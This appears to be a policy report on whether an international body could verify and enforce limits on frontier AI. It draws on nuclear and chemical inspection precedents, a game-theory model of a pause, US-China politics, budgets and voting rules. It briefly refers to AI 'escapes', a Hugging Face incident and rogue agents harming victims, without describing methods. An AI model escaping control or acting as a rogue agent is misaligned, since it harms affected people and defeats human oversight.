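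Inspectors with the power to investigate have uncovered a biological weapons programme. In the early 1990s Iraq denied having produced biological weapons. UN inspectors examined its imports and could not account for about 17 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to culture bacteria. Hospitals use the same material to diagnose infections, but in far smaller amounts. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, and after a senior official defected the following month, it admitted putting them in weapons. The import records helped even though the material was legal, which is encouraging for an agency that would have to track chips.

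### Euratom's binding powers

The closest precedent for inspectors with authority over companies is Euratom, the European nuclear community that six countries founded in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission. Nuclear companies report their material directly to the Commission rather than through their governments, and inspectors have access at all times to the places, records and people they need for their checks. If a company refuses, the Commission can get an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards.

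The Commission can also punish a company by warning it, withdrawing its nuclear material or putting it under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside management over failures in its handling of nuclear material, and the court upheld the decision. In 2004 it ordered the British government to deal with an old storage pond at Sellafield whose contents inspectors could not properly check. Neither decision needed a vote in the Security Council or the consent of the country concerned.

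Euratom's inspectors check civilian plants in France, which has nuclear weapons, and did so in Britain until it left Euratom. This suggests that a great power can accept supranational inspection of its industry if its military work is exempt. Euratom's safeguards do not cover material that a state sets aside for defence, and France developed its nuclear arsenal while it was a member. An AI agency with the same exemption would not cover purely military systems, which the EU's AI Act also excludes.

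Euratom's record is weaker evidence about detection than about access. Its members are allies with shared courts and a common market, and none is known to have tried to hide a bomb programme from the Commission. Its inspectors have mostly dealt with poor bookkeeping, so nobody knows how a member would have treated them if it had wanted to hide something vital.

### What would work for AI

Krawec compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI, without taking a position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Each tool gets an assessment of its technical difficulty, the institutions it would need, who would support it and how soon it could start. Three examples show the range:

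- A database of public information is highly feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers and social media posts, adds new material twice a day and has analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission.
- Voluntary reporting is moderately feasible. Companies already publish reports on new models, and they could add known incidents and the results of tests. It depends on their willingness.
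- A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre has low feasibility for now, because it would need an agency with the power to demand it.

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. The database would be the easiest to build, but it could miss a secret laboratory that stayed out of the news. The inventory would make chips much harder to hide, but it is the only tool that needs a treaty. Krawec therefore recommends combining public information, voluntary disclosures and outside checks, so that each can expose errors in the others.

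In nuclear, chemical and biological arms control, defectors, exiles and spy satellites often provided the first clue, and inspectors then established what had happened. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval or special rules about hardware. An AI monitoring agency would want all of these, because inspectors may search the wrong building without a tip, and an inspection is needed to confirm whether the tip is true.

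| Inspection tool | How well it would carry over to AI |
|---|---|
| Inventories and accounting | Well for chips, badly for model weights |
| Seals and cameras | Well for stored or idle chips; a camera cannot show what a running chip is computing |
| Environmental samples | Badly, because training leaves no lasting residue in the building |
| Short-notice visits | Well for known sites, if inspectors arrive before the operator can delete the records |
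| Import and sales records | Fairly well, though large purchases of chips are normal |

Accounting could be easier for chips than for plutonium, because inspectors can count chips exactly and notice if any are missing. But someone can copy model weights without removing the original, so an inventory would show no loss. South Africa could show that its known stock of weapons material matched its production records, but a developer that deleted a dangerous model in front of inspectors would have no comparable way to prove that no copy survived.

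Past activity would also be harder to reconstruct. The North Korean samples revealed work done one to three years earlier. A data centre gives off heat while it trains a model, but a few days later it may be using the same chips to serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would therefore depend on logs recorded during training.

Another problem is that AI chips have civilian uses, so a large stock of them is no evidence of a violation. Uranium enriched to 60% has very few peaceful uses, so a large amount of it is suspicious in itself. Chips are more like chlorine, which the Syrian government used in several attacks. Water companies need chlorine, so the chemical ban forbids using it as a weapon but not owning it. Hospitals need growth medium too, but inspectors caught Iraq because no hospital could need 17 tonnes of it. A company with 100,000 AI chips, however, can plausibly claim that it needs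 them all to serve customers and would buy more if it could.

Wasil thinks agreements can still be useful despite these difficulties. International agreements usually go through periods of good compliance and periods of tension, so the aim should be to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than to delay advanced AI forever. This is a sensible standard, and the IAEA does better by it than by one of perfect prevention. More than a decade passed between North Korea's first exposed lie and its first nuclear test, which left time for several rounds of diplomacy, but if a secret AI project needed only months, governments might get only one chance to respond.

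The nuclear precedent is least helpful on which countries to inspect first. An AI agency would have to begin with the countries furthest ahead in AI, but IAEA inspectors have spent most of their time on countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites that those five countries choose to offer.

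## Would the United States and China accept oversight?

The nuclear powers could accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it required little of them. A body that oversaw frontier AI would require the most of the United States and China, and each fears that the other would sign an agreement and then cheat. Most of the proposals fail unless both countries consent, so it matters whether restraint could be in their interest and how they have responded to much milder oversight.

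### When restraint pays

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower to pause frontier development. Each country can keep to the pause or secretly advance. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the leader and the second is its value to the follower.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
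| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The inputs are illustrative. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that successfully advances in secret gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

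Both countries would rather pause together, with a payoff of 2.5 each, than race, with a payoff of 1.0 each. But without inspections, each does better by advancing whatever the other does. Advancing raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 if the other pauses, and from 0.6 to 1.0 if the other advances. Both therefore end up racing. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections can change the result. Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a country that cheats early enough for the other to restart its own programme. The cheating country gets 1.0 if the inspectors succeed and 3.2 if they fail, or 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. That is less than the 2.5 it would get by complying if *q* is above about 32%. The threat to restart is believable because a country that has caught its rival cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

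A one-in-three chance of detection is a fairly low requirement, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If a successful secret advance were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the required chance of detection would rise to 83%. A president who believes that the first country to master AI wins everything will therefore demand much better inspections than one who expects a modest advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an agreement is more stable if a country that cheats can gain only a small lead before the others respond.

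*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The winner might lose control of what it had built, so neither country would want to race if it were sure that the other would hold back. Mutual restraint can therefore last, but so can a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

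The two kinds of dilemma can differ by a single belief, such as how likely a secret advance is to end in catastrophe. In Gan's example, a secret advance is tempting if that chance is 20% but not if it is above 34%. Fear of catastrophe is not enough to make both countries pause, however, because each still has to trust that the other will.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that governments care about how capable their AI is compared with a rival's. Its formula for national security leaves out losses from catastrophe, so a country that slows down alone only falls behind. *The Manhattan Trap* also relies on a strong assumption, that Washington would regard Chinese military dominance and loss of control as equally bad. A government that feared Chinese dominance more than loss of control would be more willing to race.

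### Why an agreement might weaken with time

Gan's main finding is that a pause becomes harder to police as it goes on. The world keeps making chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. A follower six months behind that cheated from the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, partly because it could no longer copy new discoveries from the leader. If it started cheating a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

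Inspectors then have less time to find a violation, so they have to search harder, which costs more. After about 19 months, the inspections needed to deter cheating would cost more than the pause was worth. Halving their cost would delay that point to about 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. Gan compares these results with a plan for a five-year pause by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Gan's figures depend on invented inputs, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a long pause should also limit the production of new chips.

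In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The American policy of keeping China short of chips therefore makes an agreement easier to police, but it also gives China a reason to refuse one.

### What the payoffs leave out

Gan considers only the resources that inspections would use, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare largely because the openness needed to check an agreement can threaten a country's security. Gan also assumes that every reported violation is real. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing a country, the chance of at least one false accusation during a five-year pause would be 23%, and the other country might respond by restarting its programme.

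This analysis also leaves out companies. A company that wins the race keeps much of the profit but bears only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, so it may want a race even if its country does not. American companies can lobby Congress against a treaty. Companies in both countries also know more about their own models than officials do, so a president could promise restraint in good faith and be wrong about what a laboratory in San Francisco was doing.

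Leaders may also be mistaken about who is ahead, or about whether a race exists. Around 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States had more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. A secret Chinese plan would look much the same from outside as no plan at all. But American leaders may be responding to a plan that does not exist, and their response could persuade Beijing to adopt one.

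A country could try to reassure its rivals without waiting for an agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might do this, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules it trains its models to follow. But training does not always make a model follow its rules, and other governments have no reliable way to check whether it does.

### How they have voted at the United Nations

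| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| November 2025 | Military AI and international security (committee) | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| November 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons (committee) | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| February 2026 | Appointing the Panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
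| November 2026 | Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue (committee) | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The American position hardened during this period. The UN General Assembly created the two bodies by consensus (Swiss FDFA, *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 79. UNO GV*, 2025). That November, however, the United States voted against both resolutions on military use of AI, although it had supported a similar version of the broader one a year earlier (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined it in opposing the broader resolution.

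In February the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the Panel's members, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate cited sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Panel only writes reports, so a government that objects to it is far from admitting inspectors.

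China voted for the Panel, along with Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Its delegate asked the Panel to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a core part of its work. In 2024 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes the "Xiong'an Vision", a Chinese document of October 2026 that again called for rules centred on the UN.

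These positions are weak evidence that China would accept inspectors, because they have required China to give up very little. No UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory. China also insists on national sovereignty, including in the organisation it founded in Shanghai. When governments negotiated the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, China wanted on-site inspections to be hard to start, and the final text requires 30 of 51 votes on the treaty's council to approve one.

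China supervises its own developers closely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a system of compulsory registration and testing that did not dramatically slow innovation. Chinese companies are therefore used to answering officials' questions about their models. An international body could begin by comparing the results of such national tests, which would be easier for the Chinese government to accept than foreign officials on site.

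The November 2026 vote is harder to interpret. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and supported the Panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Britain, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and Norway joined the United States in opposing it. Norway had helped write the September Call for an international institution, so it is unlikely to have been voting against oversight. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

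The text also stressed "digital sovereignty", according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. RAPSI reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, citing the UN, reports 47. The committee's vote shows that even governments that want a UN role disagree about who should shape it. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

### Chips as an offer and a grievance

Chips are probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing in return for inspections. The United States has both loosened and tightened its rules on selling them in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a change in January that let officials consider sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Sellers had to meet conditions, including third-party testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access. In May the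 Commerce Department confirmed that chip sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries need a licence wherever the subsidiaries are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The rule of 19 November went further. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Indonesia and Brazil both belong to China's new AI organisation. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

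The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. In its statement, BIS uses "super intelligence" chips to mean AI chips in general. BIS also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the AI talks with China, so the department negotiating with Beijing also helped tighten the restrictions.

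That could be useful in a bargain. The January conditions already resemble a mild form of verification, and the United States could offer more chips to companies that accepted more checks. But Beijing has reason to doubt an offer that Washington could withdraw a few months later by issuing another rule. China has also long objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. In 2024 Fu warned that planned limits on American investment could leave the world with separate sets of AI standards.

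The restrictions would also complicate a future register of chips, because a Chinese company that declared its smuggled chips would be admitting to a violation of American law. Negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty for existing stocks.

### Two-thirds of the Senate

An American president cannot ratify a treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. It approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010 by 71 to 26.

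The US Senate accepted international inspectors in 1997, when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. But it barred them from taking samples out of the country for analysis, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI treaty could keep inspectors out of almost any frontier laboratory, because the government already treats advanced AI as a security matter.

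A president could avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties by signing an executive agreement, but the next president could cancel it. Congress could also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did with the first limits on Soviet and American missiles in 1972. Either way, inspectors would probably need a new law to enter private data centres without the owners' consent.

In China, the standing committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it does not defy the Communist Party's leaders. Ratification is therefore much harder in the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. But that approval also makes an American promise more likely to outlast the president who made it.

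### What the public wants

Polls measure worry about AI much more often than support for an international body. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, for example, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it is provably safe.

In early 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave about 3,600 registered American voters a short briefing and arguments on both sides, then asked whether the United States should work to establish an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Roughly three-quarters said yes, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats. Support might shrink in a real campaign if opponents talked about Chinese inspectors in the United States.

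In a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults in Britain, conducted for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025, 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Neither question covered who should enforce such laws internationally.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, between November 2024 and January 2025. About three-quarters thought AI needed international laws. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Pew's results suggest that a body run by the United States or China would start with little public trust, though the survey did not ask about the UN.

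There is little evidence from China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. The question was also about products, and someone who likes using a chatbot may still want strict rules for superintelligence. Because Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, even a sound poll would be weaker evidence of whether they would accept oversight than an American poll is of whether the US government would.

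### What a body could do without either power

The most useful precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed it but have not ratified it. A preparatory organisation in Vienna nevertheless runs about 300 monitoring stations worldwide, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The United States and China helped this monitoring by signing the treaty and hosting stations, but the organisation cannot send inspectors until the treaty takes effect.

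An AI body could do some similar work from outside. It could test any model whose weights are public, including those from Chinese developers, without asking permission. It could collect incident reports from the victims of rogue agents, and use satellite images and trade records to estimate where chips are. Members could also use access to their markets as pressure, as the EU does. But a training run produces no shock wave that a distant station could detect, so the body would learn little about models that American and Chinese developers kept private.

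A monitoring body's standards might still influence countries that stayed outside it. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty against landmines, and although the United States, China and Russia did not, the treaty helped make the weapon unacceptable to many governments. Five European members, including Finland and Poland, decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia. Members could also leave an AI agreement if they felt threatened by a power that had never joined.

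### What might change their minds

Serious incidents have sometimes led to agreements quickly, though usually modest ones. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline within eight months. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents, and the United States, China and the Soviet Union all signed it. It required members to share information but did not create an inspectorate.

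The response to the Hugging Face incident fits this pattern. The Center for American Progress cited such escapes when it urged the United States and China to use their September meeting to gain time for safety work, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI that month, up from five in 2022. Interest had been growing for years, so the incident explains only part of the increase. The American government still rejected global oversight. A worse incident might change this, but that is conjecture, and one that looked like an attack might instead convince each country to move faster.

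Some evidence suggests that better verification makes rival countries more willing to accept oversight. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but the Senate did not approve it for sixteen years, largely because of doubts about verification. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this joint experiment with helping arms control progress. The Senate approved the treaty and a new agreement on inspections 98 to 0 in 1990. The Cold War was also ending, so better measurement was not the only cause. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment by testing chip sensors together in a data centre that holds no secrets.

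Gan estimates that halving the cost of monitoring would add about 13 months to a pause, but this figure comes from a model, so it is weaker evidence than the nuclear case. AI Frontiers also doubts that technology is the main obstacle and blames a lack of political will.

The case for shared benefits is mostly conjecture. A proposal in Lawfare for a joint American and Chinese AI laboratory rests on the idea that a share of the gains is better than the risk of coming second. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for help with nuclear power, but unlike the United States in a joint laboratory, they were not giving up a lead. No rival powers have yet agreed to develop their most important military technology together.

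## Could the body act quickly and be trusted with its power?

Even if Washington and Beijing both accepted oversight, and inspectors could catch a hidden training run, the body in charge might decide too slowly to matter, or misuse its power. Making the body faster also tends to make misuse easier, because the easiest way to speed up an institution is to let fewer people block its decisions.

### From first proposal to first inspection

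| Institution | Proposed | Founded or in force | First inspections or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 1962, after more than eight years |
| OPCW | April 1984 | April 1997 | June 1997, after thirteen years |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2026, after five years and three months |
| UN scientific panel on AI | September 2024 | August 2025 | None |
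| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | July 2025 | July 2026 | None |

(The date for the OPCW's proposal is that of an American draft treaty. Governments had already been discussing a ban in Geneva for more than a decade.)

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA on 8 December 1953, and its statute took effect on 29 July 1957 (IAEA, 2016). That was fairly quick, but the new agency had almost nothing to inspect. Its first safeguards, in 1959, covered three tonnes of uranium that Canada was supplying to Japan (IAEA, *60年原子能机构核查活动*, 2022). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the first inspection as a check on the design of a small Norwegian reactor. The first safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with Finland, took effect only in 1972.

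The UN panel and WAICO each took about a year to set up, but neither has any power to inspect. WAICO took longer if counted from President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative.

Having few parties doesn't guarantee speed either. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of on-and-off talks to conclude the 1991 START nuclear treaty.

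AI could change a great deal in that time. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty assumes, it would fall about 320-fold in the time the AI Act took, and a FLOP limit chosen at the start would be nearly useless by the end.

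OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra about 13 months after that, and two months after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Version numbers are partly a marketing choice, so a better measure of how fast the body must act may be how long a dangerous ability stays limited to a few developers. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A body that wanted to stop a new hacking ability from spreading might therefore have about half a year after the first release to do so.

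### Acting before a treaty is finished

Inspectors have sometimes started much faster. The Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm on 3 April 1991, and the IAEA's first inspection under that order began about six weeks later. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria's chemical weapons on 14 September 2013, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. In both cases an agency with trained staff already existed and the great powers wanted it to act. Iraq had also just lost a war, and Syria faced the threat of American air strikes, a kind of pressure that nobody could put on the United States or China.

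Governments can at least hire staff before a treaty takes effect. Between the signing of the chemical weapons ban in 1993 and its start in 1997, a preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors, so inspections began within weeks. Governments could do the same for an AI treaty, and its members could provisionally apply the simpler parts, such as incident reports and notice of large training runs. Provisional arrangements can last for decades. Countries applied the postwar trade rules provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced them in 1995. Chesterman and Hall likewise argue that the United States and China should not be able to hold the process "hostage at the outset".

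Once a treaty exists, changing its numbers must not require another treaty. There are several ways to arrange this:

- Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the period.
- Under the main treaty on safety at sea, technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members with half the world's merchant shipping, object.
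- Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members can tighten existing limits for everyone. Members have so far agreed by consensus.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes putting the rules into the chips. Members could then update the rules as new problems emerged, without renegotiating the treaty. Updating them this way would be very fast, but it requires secure chips that engineers are still developing.

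A new model might become dangerous in the middle of a training run, when even a three-month procedure would be too slow. The Institute's draft treaty would let the Director-General change thresholds for thirty days, and would also let the technical body pause any monitored run that showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. But the American and Chinese vetoes apply here too. The emergency power would therefore work well except in the two countries where it is most likely to be needed, since either could cancel a pause at its own laboratories on the day it began.

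### What inspectors cost, and what companies can spend

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. Member states froze the total at its 2025 level without adjusting for inflation, although the agency expects more work. In a statement on the 2027 budget, the EU says the agency's legal duties will probably require more money. The agency has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

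The chemical weapons inspectorate is smaller. For 2026, its members approved 210 inspections of the chemical industry and a budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. In the same decision, they called on 32 countries to pay their overdue contributions (OPCW, 2025).

A new UN agency would also have to compete for scarce money. The United Nations approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before. The budget largely follows a proposal to cut staff posts by almost 19%, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

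According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic alone has about $131 billion on hand and has committed about $800 billion to compute. At $1.15 to the euro, the $131 billion would pay for the IAEA's verification work for more than 600 years.

The gap in pay matters more than the gap in budgets, since an inspectorate needs staff who understand frontier models but doesn't have to train the models itself. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, estimated the pay at $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. In 2025, leading American AI laboratories commonly advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, excluding shares. The UK's AI Security Institute offered its technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000.

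Some good researchers accept lower pay for work they think is important, and the six METR staff inside Anthropic show that a small team with good access can learn a lot. National institutes are also growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the British institute in October. But the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, and a world body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

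Charging AI companies a fee would raise enough money to fund the body. The European Central Bank charges the banks it supervises a total of more than €600 million a year. A single fee of 0.1% on Anthropic's compute commitments would raise about $800 million, roughly four years of the IAEA's verification budget. The fee would have to be compulsory, so that a company could not withhold it after an unwelcome report.

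Governments can withhold money too. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, lost the job in April 2002 after the United States, the largest contributor, campaigned for his removal and threatened to stop paying. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded damages, but his successor was already in office. The Institute's draft treaty has a similar weakness, because the United States and China would at first pay the whole regular budget and could together recall the Director-General.

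### Who could order a halt

Imagine a council with fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Inspectors report good evidence of a forbidden training run in the United States or China. Thirteen members vote to halt the run, while the host country and one small ally vote against.

| Voting rule | Needed for a halt | Run in the United States | Run in China |
|---|---|---|---|
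| Unanimity | All 15 votes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Qualified majority of two-thirds | 10 votes | Halted | Halted |
| Votes weighted by compute | More than half of members' compute | Blocked | Halted |
| Security Council rule | 9 votes and no permanent member against | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reversed rule | The inspectors' order stands unless 10 members cancel it | Halted | Halted |

The result under weighted votes assumes that the United States has about three quarters of the compute and China about 15%, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025. China would have little reason to join a body in which only its rival could protect itself. A high threshold can also give a member with a fairly small share of the votes a veto. The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85% of the vote, so it can block those decisions alone.

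The votes on the Syrian chemical attacks show the same contrast. In November 2017, eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to continue the inquiry, but Russia vetoed the extension. Seven months later, members of the OPCW, where Russia had no veto, voted 82 to 24 to take over the task.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) therefore recommends designing any veto over AI so that powerful states cannot use it to shield themselves. The chemical weapons ban does this for inspections. When the Executive Council votes on whether to stop a challenge inspection, neither the country that requested it nor the country under suspicion takes part.

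This is much harder for a halt, because a majority could order one but not carry it out. The American or Chinese government would still control the building, the electricity and the police, and it could leave the agreement. The founders of the UN accepted the veto largely because the great powers would not have joined without it.

A more realistic aim is to limit what a veto can stop. The host government could be allowed to veto sanctions but not an inspection, the publication of its findings or a thirty-day pause. Other governments would then know about the training run and have a month to respond. These limits would not reliably halt the run, but without them the host could use its veto on the first day and deny other governments both the evidence and the time to act.

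### Would it concentrate power, or limit it?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their proposed agreement, such as central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because a private company, possibly working with a government, would probably build superintelligence first. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, they think perhaps one to ten people would control it.

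Nobody can test that prediction yet, but power is concentrated now. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust that is supposed to check them. The American government has blocked two of Anthropic's models, and it decides which countries may buy the best chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists monopoly over compute, data, algorithms and chip manufacturing among the risks that need international coordination. So a global body would not be taking power from a world where many people share it.

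The body might still be unsafe, since it would have no rival to keep it in check. The danger depends largely on whether it could only halt AI training or could also use the models itself. An inspectorate with the power to halt training could do serious economic damage, but it would have no model to use for conquest. An organisation that ran most of the world's frontier compute could, in principle, do both, so the objection is strongest against pooled compute. An agency that only tested models would be the least dangerous, but it would also do the least to stop a company or government from taking control.

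### The proposed checks and their price

A narrow mandate is the simplest protection. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the IAEA highly on this point because the agency verifies and reports, while national authorities regulate their own nuclear industries. An AI body could likewise cover only the largest training runs and leave privacy, copyright and ordinary products to governments. But as models need less compute to reach the same capabilities, the body would be under pressure to lower its compute threshold and cover more developers each year. Its founding treaty could let the technical committee adjust the threshold within fixed limits and require a vote of the members to lower it further.

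Courts can correct individual mistakes. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a Security Council committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the measure as it applied to him, because nobody had told him what the evidence was or let him answer it. The next year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. A company under a halt order would need a similar right to challenge it from the start.

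Judicial review can take years, though. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and a court annulled most of the decision in 2022. An AI court would need to rule within weeks, with the pause in force while it deliberated. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* suggests the WTO's dispute system as a model because of its clear rules and transparent process. WTO panel rulings stand unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them, so the loser has no veto. But the United States still obstructed the system by blocking the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeal court has had too few judges to hear a case.

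Dividing control among several states protects against capture. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, several major states would have to approve every rule in the chips, which would make it hard to use the rules for one country's political ends. Chips that could verify but not enforce would give no state new power to coerce others. But requiring several states to approve each rule gives each of them a veto, so a necessary update could wait for years.

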